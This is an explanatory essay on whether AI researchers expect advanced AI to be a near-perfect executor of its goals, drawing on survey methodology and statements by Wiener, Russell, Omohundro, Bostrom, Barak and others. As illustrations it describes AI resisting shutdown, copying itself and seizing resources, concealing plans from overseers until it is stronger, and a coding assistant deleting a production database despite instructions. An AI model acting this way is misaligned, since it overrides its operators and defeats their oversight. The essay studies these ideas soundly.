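# Do AI researchers expect advanced AI to be a near-perfect executor of its goals? What surveys and named experts show

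## What the view says, and what it means for a view to be widely held

A near-perfect executor is an AI system that achieves whatever goal it has, consistently and with few errors, whether or not the goal is the one people wanted. Nobody has built one, but some well-known arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely on the idea that a future system will be one. If a system will reliably achieve its goal, the remaining question is whether it has the right goal. Researchers call the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want the alignment problem. A near-perfect executor would make this problem more serious, because it would pursue a slightly wrong goal as effectively as a right one.

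Whether AI researchers expect such machines is a separate question from what machines will do, and it requires different evidence. It is easy to answer carelessly because "AI experts believe" can refer to almost any group of experts and almost any belief. Both need to be defined before anyone counts how many experts hold the view.

### Four claims in one picture

The view is that advanced AI will be highly capable, behave coherently (one consistent set of goals will explain most of what it does), pursue its stated goal literally, and make few errors. A researcher can accept any of these four claims and doubt the rest.

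Capability is the easiest of these properties to separate from the others. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split one argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a separate probability. By "advanced capability" he meant only that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. He treated planning and strategic awareness as separate properties. A system plans if it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would lead to. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

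Carlsmith also said he was not assuming that a planning system must maximise anything, plan in all circumstances, or keep the same objectives from one situation to the next. His case for serious danger therefore does not depend on AI being a near-perfect executor of its goals. Because a researcher can find that case convincing while expecting advanced AI to be erratic, the number of worried researchers does not measure how many hold the view.

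Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a group that runs some of the largest surveys of published AI researchers, questioned how coherent goal-directed systems can be in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The strictest kind of coherent agent is a utility maximiser, which always takes the option that scores highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Doing that exactly is computationally intractable, so Grace concluded that every goal-directed thing in the physical world is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards some outcome but doesn't take every chance to bring it about. She imagined a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. It would be useful and might rarely fail within the house, but it would not search for new ways to tidy, and there is no reason to expect it to keep pursuing tidiness in a strange setting. A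 near-perfect executor would be far more coherent than this machine. It would be close to what the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls supercoherence, which is behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or institution.

Literal pursuit is the claim that a system will pursue its goal as worded, not as intended. Grace's example is an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might benefit the company for a time, then gather influence and pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society. Someone who expects future systems to work out what their users meant rejects this claim but may still accept the other three.

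Safety engineers treat low error as separate from capability, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They split reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause, and argued that all four are independent of raw capability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The evidence covers models up to early 2026, and later systems may differ, but it shows that capability and reliability need not rise together.

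Calling an AI agent "consistent" doesn't mean that it usually succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. "Few errors" is also imprecise. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but a researcher who expects AI to make few errors may mean one task in twenty.

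### Obedience, wrong goals and control

The definition covers both an AI that is effective at doing what people tell it to do and one that is just as effective at pursuing a goal nobody wanted. An enthusiast and a pessimist can therefore agree about how well advanced AI will pursue its goals and disagree only about what those goals will be.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, supply some arithmetic for telling the executor of a wrong goal from a system that merely blunders. They divide a model's error into two parts:

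error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent deviation from the target, and variance is scatter from one attempt to the next. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option shows bias, while a model that picks a different option each time shows variance. Variance divided by total error gives a number between 0 and 1 called error-incoherence. For example, two hypothetical systems might each have a total error of 0.10. If bias² accounts for 0.09 of the first system's error, its error-incoherence is 0.1 and it fails much as the executor of a wrong goal would. If variance accounts for 0.09 of the second system's error, its error-incoherence is 0.9 and it fails mostly through inconsistent mistakes. The ratio doesn't measure how much error there is, so it cannot identify a system that reliably carries out the goal it was given, which would have hardly any error.

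Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into the gap between what people intended and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the model actually does. Either gap can produce a wrong goal. In the revenue example, the makers set a bad target. In other cases, they might set a good one and still end up with a system that pursues something else. A survey question about machines that do exactly what people literally asked covers bad targets but not failures of training.

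An AI can also have the right motive and execute badly. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By his definition, an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. So a researcher can expect the alignment problem, as Christiano defines it, to be solved without expecting AI to execute its goals near-perfectly.

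Whether people could control such a machine is a separate question. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. An obedient executor that accepts an order to shut down poses no such problem for whoever gives the orders, though it might for everyone else. An executor with a wrong goal might well resist if the hypothesis of instrumental convergence is right. This hypothesis holds that very different goals lead capable systems to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. But a system can also fail to follow directions because it is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Researchers who fear loss of control may have any of these cases in mind.

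### Expecting, assuming, planning for and wanting

Researchers write about near-perfect executors for several reasons. They may be forecasting that someone will build one, assuming one for the sake of argument, planning for one as a worst case, or describing one they want to build.

Philosophers distinguish accepting a proposition from believing it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that people can reasonably accept a proposition in one setting and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere pretence. Cohen, in a book about belief and acceptance, held that acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, whereas belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. A paper that opens with "let the agent maximise its expected reward" fits the description of acceptance well. The author chooses the assumption and relies on it fully throughout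 the proof, whether she thinks it 90 per cent or 2 per cent likely that real systems will behave that way.

Worst-case planning is harder to tell apart from belief. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) compares it to cryptography, where researchers design a scheme assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. A cryptographer can agree that this assumption is unrealistically pessimistic and still keep it, because a scheme that is secure against a constant eavesdropper is also secure against an occasional one. Alignment researchers do something similar when they expect to have tools for looking inside a model but develop a training method as if they had none.

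The same essay gives a reason why researchers with fairly hopeful forecasts may work on grim scenarios. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research advances, a little extra progress lowers the chance of catastrophe, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent, so the same work reduces the risk about 25 times as much in the more dangerous world. On this reasoning, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should still work on situations worse than she expects, so her choice of topic is a poor guide to her forecast.

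Not every pessimistic assumption is just a working method. The essay also describes cases in which people should believe the worst, above all when a capable system is actively searching for a way past its overseers. The assumption alone does not show whether someone believes it or is only using it as a working method, so it is necessary to ask them.

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, designs shutdown mechanisms. One of her theorems assumes an agent that maximises its reward without error, and she tests each mechanism against a simulated opponent that makes no mistakes. She would also be delighted if a company built a tireless, obedient executor to run drug-screening experiments. But when a colleague asks her for a forecast, she gives a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build a near-perfect executor in her lifetime. She expects very capable systems that still make mistakes. A reader who inferred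 her opinion from her papers and talks would wrongly conclude that she expects near-perfect executors, and could cite her theorem, her tests and her hopes for drug screening as evidence.

### Who, how many and when

Someone who calls a view widely held is claiming that at least a certain share of some group holds it at a certain time, even if they don't specify the share, the group or the time.

The population might be everyone who publishes AI research, AI safety specialists (researchers who work mainly on the risks of advanced AI), or the staff of the leading laboratories. These groups overlap but may answer differently. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, point out that anyone who wanted a very high level of agreement on human-caused climate change could survey only authors for the IPCC, the United Nations climate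 panel. Specialists know the subject best, but there are few of them, and small groups are more prone to self-selection and echo chambers. People may also enter AI safety because they already hold the view.

"Widely held" might mean that a majority holds the view, that the largest group does, or that a substantial minority does. Other fields offer little help in choosing. Researchers in the health sciences often seek consensus through Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 of these studies and found that 81 per cent defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. But according to *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, one review found cut-offs from 20 to 100 per cent, though most studies required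 at least 60.

Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers, and all of them answer a clear question about whether advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor of its goals.

| Group | Yes | No | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| Staff of leading laboratories | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| All other AI authors | 145 | 405 | 250 | 800 |
| Whole field | 240 | 470 | 290 | 1,000 |

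Three journalists report different levels of support for the view that advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor of its goals. Their figures are all correct, but each covers a different group. The first looked at safety specialists and writes that most experts hold the view. The second visited the laboratories and reports that it is the most common opinion there, though short of a majority. The third looked at the whole field and found that 24 per cent hold the view, while almost twice as many reject it.

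The date of a survey matters because people change their minds. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of the kind of catastrophe he describes happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. A survey of a whole field may also go out of date quickly.

The word "expect" can mislead when applied to an average forecast. If ten researchers each put the chance of an outcome at 40 per cent, the average forecast is 40 per cent, but none of them thinks the outcome more likely than not.

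### What a survey can get wrong

Surveys reach only part of a population. Surveyors draw their invitees from a list called a sampling frame. Vickers and colleagues compiled theirs from public information about scientists at 30 academic institutions in 12 countries, and left out scientists in industry. A survey of AI opinion with a similar frame would miss most of the staff at the leading laboratories.

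The response rate is the share of invitees who answer. Vickers and colleagues received 6,807 answers from 20,085 invitations, or 33.9 per cent, compared with 7 to 25 per cent for the similar surveys they list. A low rate biases the results if the people who don't reply think differently from those who do, which is called non-response bias. Nobody knows what the other two-thirds would have said, but there was a hint of this bias in the replies. Agreement that science has put the viral cause of COVID-19 beyond reasonable doubt was 95.2 per cent halfway through the survey and 93.2 per cent by the end, which implies about 89 per cent among the later respondents.

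A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its subject. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement. Vickers and colleagues surveyed the institution again with a Spanish version that referred to what scientific evidence shows and dropped the phrase about reasonable doubt, and agreement rose above 99 per cent. The second round received only 143 replies, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of the institution's scientists had changed their minds about the virus.

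Measured agreement also depends on how replies are scored. Vickers and colleagues showed that one set of replies yields four different agreement scores, depending on two ordinary decisions: whether to drop neutral answers and whether to give "strongly agree" double weight. In the imaginary field of 1,000, leaving out the unsure raises support for the view from 24 per cent to 34 per cent.

A survey question has construct validity if it measures the idea it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the most serious difficulty in surveying views on near-perfect executors, because many related questions look like adequate substitutes. Ruth could agree that the alignment problem is important, that people might lose control of AI, and that researchers should prepare for highly competent systems with the wrong goals, all without changing her 5 per cent forecast.

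## What named experts have said on the record

Since at least 1960, researchers have described machines that carry out their instructions too well. Some were warning about a type of design, some were working out what would follow from an assumption, and at least one was describing a machine he hoped to see. Few were making a plain forecast. Readers can rarely tell from a quotation alone what the researcher was doing, so the surrounding argument matters more than the most memorable line.

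### Genies and bottle factories

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A huge stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son.

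Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. The machine can do damage by acting faster than they can notice and respond, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

Wiener didn't expect machines to be free of error. The draughts programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, but they played the endgame clumsily because most of them used the same strategy from start to finish. He also doubted that a perfect game was a realistic idea for any serious contest. And he rejected the idea of a perfectly obedient machine: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have dominated a duller master. Of the four claims that make up the view, Wiener supports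 only the claim that machines pursue their goals literally, and he offers it as a reason to be careful.

### Russell's argument

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a mathematical account of the genie problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose a system is optimising a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

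Competence makes an omission in a controller's objective more harmful. For example, a pump might send 1,000 litres of water to a farm each hour and lower a pond by one centimetre. If the controller's only objective is to maximise the litres delivered, it will run the pump 24 hours a day and lower the pond by 24 centimetres, even if the last few thousand litres are worth almost nothing to the farmer. A less competent controller with the same objective that ran the pump for only six hours would lower the pond by six centimetres.

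Russell's comment also contained two premises, which the Oxford research institute FHI quoted on its website. The first is that designers may fail to match the machine's objective to human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. These premises describe what a strong optimiser would do but leave open whether advanced AI will be one.

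Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argued that AI researchers have worked since the field's beginnings within a "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. They count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell argued that this works on a simulated Go board, where the programmer can state the objective completely, but fails in the real world because nobody can do so there. Disaster then requires only a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly, even if the machine does not spontaneously develop its own goals. Russell thought that the standard model made this future "almost inevitable".

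That forecast is strong, but it depends on the field keeping the standard model, which Russell wants it to drop. He wants machines to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He and his colleagues study this as an "assistance game", in which the human knows her preferences and the robot has to learn them.

A robot that is unsure whether an action is good for its owner has a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 6 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2. If the robot waits, and she switches it off only when the action would harm her, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. A robot that was certain the action was good would expect no gain from waiting. The result depends on the owner choosing well, and Russell admits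 that people often don't. A machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

By 2024 Russell himself applied the genie argument to fewer systems. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective. Developers train them to imitate people, and since people pursue goals, the simplest way for a model to imitate them may be to acquire similar goals. The model might then pursue those goals on its own behalf. His example was a chatbot trying to persuade a user to marry it, which is a normal goal for a person but a bizarre one for a machine. This concern is about how models acquire goals and doesn't require them to be especially good at achieving them, so the 2014 sentence is poor evidence of what Russell expects from language models.

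In the same talk, he asked for a mathematical problem that would leave people happy with the result no matter how well a machine solved it. He was planning for a perfect solver, which doesn't necessarily mean he expected one.

### Will machines make themselves rational?

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, Steve Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. As an example, he said that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, all to play more chess.

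The argument starts from the value of self-improvement. A faster algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, so a system that can rewrite its own software has a strong reason to do so. Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to say what it would change. As he stated it, an agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, given its own probability estimates, or else be open to exploitation. For example, a traveller might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, three moves cost her three dollars and return her to where she started.

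Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could examine itself for every possible weakness, and would want to remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix. At the limit of this process, he argued, the AI would be a rational economic agent.

"Limit" and "not too expensive" are important qualifications. In the abstract of *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro predicted only that systems would strive to approximate rational economic behaviour. Halfway through the talk, he invited his audience to assume that all AIs want to be rational. He had used the same idea as the conclusion of one argument and the premise of the next within ten minutes.

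Even an agent that fully satisfied the theorem might not be a near-perfect executor of its goals. Its choices would be consistent given its beliefs, but those beliefs could be false. A chess robot with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose if it has a bad model of its opponent. To conclude that a self-improving system would succeed, Omohundro needs the further claim that improving itself will also make it very good at predicting the world. That is plausible for a machine that can redesign itself, but the example of the traveller who wastes money is not evidence for it.

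In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Omohundro's idea and stated it more cautiously. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. This thesis covers only which minds are possible. In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes further, but claims only that many intelligent agents are *likely* to share certain sub-goals.

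Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence is by definition very good at the skills needed to achieve goals. He concedes in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in this practical sense in every domain. When he discusses how to predict an AI's behaviour, he says that it will pursue its designers' goal *if* they succeed in engineering it to do so stably.

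Bostrom used less hedged language in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor, and says the best way to do so may be to turn him into a grinning idiot. If that action would best realise the goal, "the AI will take it", and if the AI is still too weak to get away with the plan, it might hide the plan until it is stronger. This is a step in a scenario about an AI that already has a certain goal and pursues it very well, though out of context it reads like a prediction about AI in general. Bostrom's most famous example has the same form. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he asks readers to consider an agent whose goal is as many paperclips as possible and which is "powerful enough to get its way".

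In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace observed that his worst failures require a great deal of success, enough to make "an unprecedentedly competent agent". She compared two mistakes with a satellite navigation device. Someone who types in the wrong address will travel efficiently to the wrong place, but someone who wires the insides wrongly will probably have a device that doesn't work at all. She proposed further research on whether people who failed with AI would really have had enough success for their creation to take over the world. She later questioned how coherent such agents could be.

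The same notes describe how Bostrom's imagined agent would respond to a request for exactly ten paperclips. It would make ten, then keep gathering resources to become slightly more certain that there really are ten, whereas most human workers would recount them and stop. Bostrom's scenarios therefore depend heavily on the agent being coherent and pursuing its goal literally. But he mostly assumes these traits, so the scenarios are a poor measure of how likely he thought such an agent was.

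### Danger without perfection

An AI could cause a catastrophe while falling well short of near-perfect execution. Carlsmith's case for serious danger allows for this, since he declined to assume that a planning system maximises anything. Barnett and Gillen are far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, but their 2024 report, *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, also allows for it. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they state that the views in the report are their own.

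They consider AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can list all the obstacles to such a project in advance. An AI that stored a response to each possible obstacle would need a vast amount of computation, and would still have no response to a new kind of obstacle. It is more efficient to store the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle arises. They reason that an AI that has already overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of one goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same sort. They therefore expect a capable AI scientist to be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that people will be able to describe its behaviour well as choosing actions to bring about outcomes.

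Their formal definition makes clear that this is different from perfection. Let *a* stand for an AI's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, and *g* for whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information (how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another) and ε is a small number. In words, once an observer knows how the world turned out, the actions that led there tell her almost nothing more about whether the AI achieved its goal. "Remove this patient's cancer" passes the test. "Always act kindly" does not, because an observer has to look at the actions themselves. The definition describes a type of goal and not skill at reaching it, so even an AI that fails every time can satisfy it.

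Barnett and Gillen also describe ways a goal-directed AI might pursue its goals imperfectly. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. An AI choosing among lotteries may fail to avoid a sure loss. Barnett and Gillen point out that people also give up on their goals, yet have been consistent enough to reshape the world. They predict that an AI capable of hard science will be persistent enough to be dangerous, and that current training methods are too imprecise to give it the right goals. They are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but think some sections of their report likely contain mistakes.

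Barnett and Gillen agree with Grace's 2022 essay that exact optimisation is out of reach. But their argument implies that reflexes like those of her house-tidying machine are not enough for the hardest work, because they will keep failing on new obstacles. The main question is how much general, goal-directed persistence original science requires. Someone could agree with Barnett and Gillen on that question and still not expect advanced AI to be a near-perfect executor of its goals.

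### Hoping for an obedient machine

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI when he wrote *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), wants AI whose sole goal is maximum obedience to its instructions, and believes developers will be able to train it at any level of intelligence. He also believes people could examine its reasoning and actions in as much detail as they liked. He expects AIs like this to account for the vast majority of the world's total intelligence in the first years or decades after AI reaches human level.

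Barak calls intelligence and obedience "independent qualities", whereas Wiener thought the opposite. Barak's view is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, with obedience as the goal instead of paperclips. Unlike the genies in the stories, which follow wishes literally, his machines would do their best to follow people's intent as well as their words.

Barak promises better and better approximations, but no 100 per cent guarantees against errors, and he compares the problem to cryptography. Adding one bit to a secret key halves an attacker's chance of guessing it, so 14 extra bits cut the chance by a factor of 16,384. If the chance fell only with the square of the resources spent, the same improvement would take 128 times the resources. Barak says that nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment will depend on computing power. Near-perfect obedience may be feasible if the relationship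 is like the one for keys, but developers may have to settle for much less if it follows the square.

Barak worries that while obedience is still imperfect, companies may deploy AIs that seem safe enough and discover the damaging exceptions too late. Such partial success worries him more than total failure. He also worries that once obedience is very good, governments may use it against their own citizens. He mentions Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose refusal, in Barak's view, helped avert nuclear war. A government would be unlikely to deploy an AI that might behave like either of them.

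The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Grace quoted in her reading-group notes, also assumed competence but drew an optimistic conclusion. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said that being smart is not the same as wanting something. An AI could therefore be fully capable of solving problems and have no desire to dominate anyone. Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but argues that an AI could seek control without any desire to dominate, because control over resources helps with almost any goal. Pinker, Bostrom and Barak can all imagine an AI that pursues its goals extremely well. They disagree about what it would do to people, so counting only the worried experts would understate support for the premise.

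### Doubts about competence

Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition, thought people were worrying about the wrong thing. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay Russell was answering, he described recommendation systems that steer people's choices of films, books and partners without anyone being able to tell whether the advice is good. The systems learn from choices that earlier recommendations have already shaped, so they may only be measuring which manipulations work. Lanier said the result was "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

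Lanier also asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people at random. Because it makes little difference to the victims whether terrorists or an AI sent the drones, he wanted policymakers to concentrate on the drones themselves. This is a good reason to control weapons, but it doesn't show that future AI will be bad at pursuing goals. Lanier said that no algorithm was good enough to run such an attack "for the time being", and his examples were the commercial systems of 2014. His essay is better evidence that he doubted the claims then made for AI than of what he expected from advanced AI.

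A participant in Grace's reading group raised a more general objection, borrowed from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon observed that people "satisfice" rather than optimise, which means they pick an option that is good enough and move on to the next problem. On this view, a sensibly designed machine would satisfice too, because full optimisation takes more computing time the more knowledge about the real world a system has to take into account. Another participant replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single objective. Neither argument settles the matter, because a limited machine can't optimise everything but might still have a standard of "good enough" far above any human's.

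Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has pressed a different doubt, that more intelligent systems may become less coherent, and this began a dispute of its own.

### What a list of names can show

The table lists the statements by date. Several express more than one attitude, and the last column gives only the parts of the view that each statement supports or rejects.

| Who and when | What they said | Attitude | Bearing on the view |
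|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | A fast machine may carry out a purpose that people did not really want | Planning for a bad case | Supports literal pursuit; rejects complete obedience |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Self-improving AI will tend towards a rational economic agent | Forecast, later used as an assumption | Supports capability, coherence and literal pursuit |
| Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 | A superintelligence could have almost any goal and would pursue it resourcefully | Mostly assumption | Supports capability, coherence and literal pursuit |
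| Lanier, 2014 | The algorithms bring mass incompetence | Criticism of AI at the time | Doubts capability and low error |
| Pinker, 2014 | AI could solve problems well without wanting power | Assumption | Supports capability |
| Russell, 2014 to 2024 | Competent machines with fixed, badly specified objectives lead to disaster | Conditional forecast; wants another design | Supports capability and literal pursuit |
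| Carlsmith, 2021 | Planning systems may seek power without maximising anything | Forecast, with probabilities | Supports capability; does not need near-perfection |
| Grace, 2022 | Real systems can only be "pseudo-agents" | Doubt | Rejects strict coherence |
| Barnett and Gillen, 2024 | AI that can do hard science will pursue outcomes well enough to be dangerous | Forecast | Supports capability and approximate coherence |
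| Barak, 2025 | Developers can build highly intelligent AI whose only goal is obedience | Forecast and wish | Supports capability, coherence and low error; rejects literal pursuit |

Omohundro and Barak come closest to forecasting a near-perfect executor, though they have very different machines in mind. Their statements show that serious experts hold this view or something near it.

The table cannot show how many researchers hold the view. It includes people because they wrote something memorable, and a researcher who expects advanced AI to be fairly reliable and somewhat muddled has little reason to write an essay saying so. It also omits Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yann LeCun and Eric Drexler, who are all prominent in the debate and could change the balance. Open letters have a similar weakness, because people choose whether to sign them.

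The statements are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the experts had reached the same conclusion separately. Bostrom credits Omohundro's "pioneering papers" with the idea behind instrumental convergence. Russell retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener had used, and ends his 2022 essay by quoting Bostrom. FHI, where Bostrom worked, presented Russell's comment as a description of its own position.

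When these writers make claims about the whole field, the claims are about AI's capability. Russell wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level AI this century, citing a survey by Grace and her colleagues. He didn't say how many expected it to execute its goals near-perfectly.

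## A dispute over who holds the view: the "hot mess" exchange, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, published a blog post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued that smarter AI would probably be less coherent, which would make one well-known story of AI catastrophe unlikely. He also wrote that most work on the danger "assumes that, unlike us, smart AI will not be a hot mess." That attributes something close to the near-perfect executor view to most of the field, and readers soon argued about who holds the view as well as whether it is true.

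### The evidence for "most"

In the story Sohl-Dickstein had in mind, machines as intelligent as the smartest humans are followed by far more intelligent ones. These later machines are "super-effective at achieving whatever goal they are programmed or trained to pursue", so even a slightly wrong goal ends in disaster. That description is close to the definition of a near-perfect executor. Sohl-Dickstein thought it relied on an unstated assumption that superintelligent machines would also be supercoherent.

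He gave no count of papers or researchers to support "most". His only reference, a footnote, cites Grace's 2022 essay for the claim that the fear rests on this assumption, not for the claim about most work. The essay couldn't have supplied a count, because Grace was listing gaps in the argument for AI risk, and she acknowledged that others might have filled them in "countless writings on this topic that I haven't read".

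He also varies his wording, referring to "most work", a "common narrative" and, near the end of the post, "many popular fears". These are different claims, since a fear can be popular with the public but rare in research papers.

The claim still spread quickly. That same month, *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the sentence about most work and called the essay "speculative but interesting".

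### Fourteen people and sixty things

To test the link between intelligence and coherence, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then sorted the 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the sorters had also written a list.

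He didn't tell the sorters his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each of them. He asked each sorter about only one of the two qualities, so nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other. He asked the intelligence group to judge how capable each entity was, ignoring how well it used that capability. He asked the coherence group one question, phrased three ways: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as optimising a single fixed measure, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a mess of self-undermining behaviour.

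The smarter one group ranked something, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The pattern appeared among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. The sorters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they may have understood the question differently. He called the exercise a pilot whose results were suggestive at most.

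On LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI, one reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* went through the individual rankings and found that only two of the five people sorting by intelligence had placed the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The reader also thought the pattern looked weak among the humans alone.

Other readers suggested that the sorters had been measuring simplicity. Lauro Langosco pointed out that a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy, so people will naturally say that one fixed goal explains a simple thing better than a complicated one. Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever even when it needs water, so it is bad at pursuing water, but it seems coherent because there is so little behaviour to explain.

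The list of institutions has another problem, which one commenter called a collider. The way institutions were chosen can make clever ones seem more muddled even if the two qualities are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 institutions, 25 in each combination of clever or dull and coherent or muddled. People asked to name well-known institutions won't think of the 25 that are both dull and muddled. Among the remaining 75, all the dull ones are coherent but only half the clever ones are, so clever institutions seem more likely to be muddled.

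Even if the exercise had been flawless, it would be weak evidence of how many researchers expect a near-perfect executor. The sorters judged things that already existed, from ants to the US Congress, and nobody asked them where a superintelligent AI would fall. Someone could rank every existing language model as a mess and still expect engineers to build a supercoherent machine in 20 years. The forecast was Sohl-Dickstein's alone, not the shared opinion of 14 people, and he made it by extending a trend beyond everything on the list. He acknowledged that the trend might break if very intelligent systems used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, which Omohundro had predicted in 2008.

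### The people described reply

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion rejected the premise that most work on AI risk assumes AI will be less messy than humans, and reported planning for AIs about as messy as people, "at least at first". That qualification is compatible with expecting supercoherent AI later. The commenter also complained that Sohl-Dickstein had called the idea a common assumption when people had argued for and against it at length. That is a fair complaint about his reading, but it partly supports him, since anyone who defended the idea at length presumably believed it.

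Jakub, who posted *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) on another forum, also doubted the word "most". He thought few alignment researchers would accept that description of their own research. Like Sohl-Dickstein, he was giving an impression and had not counted anyone.

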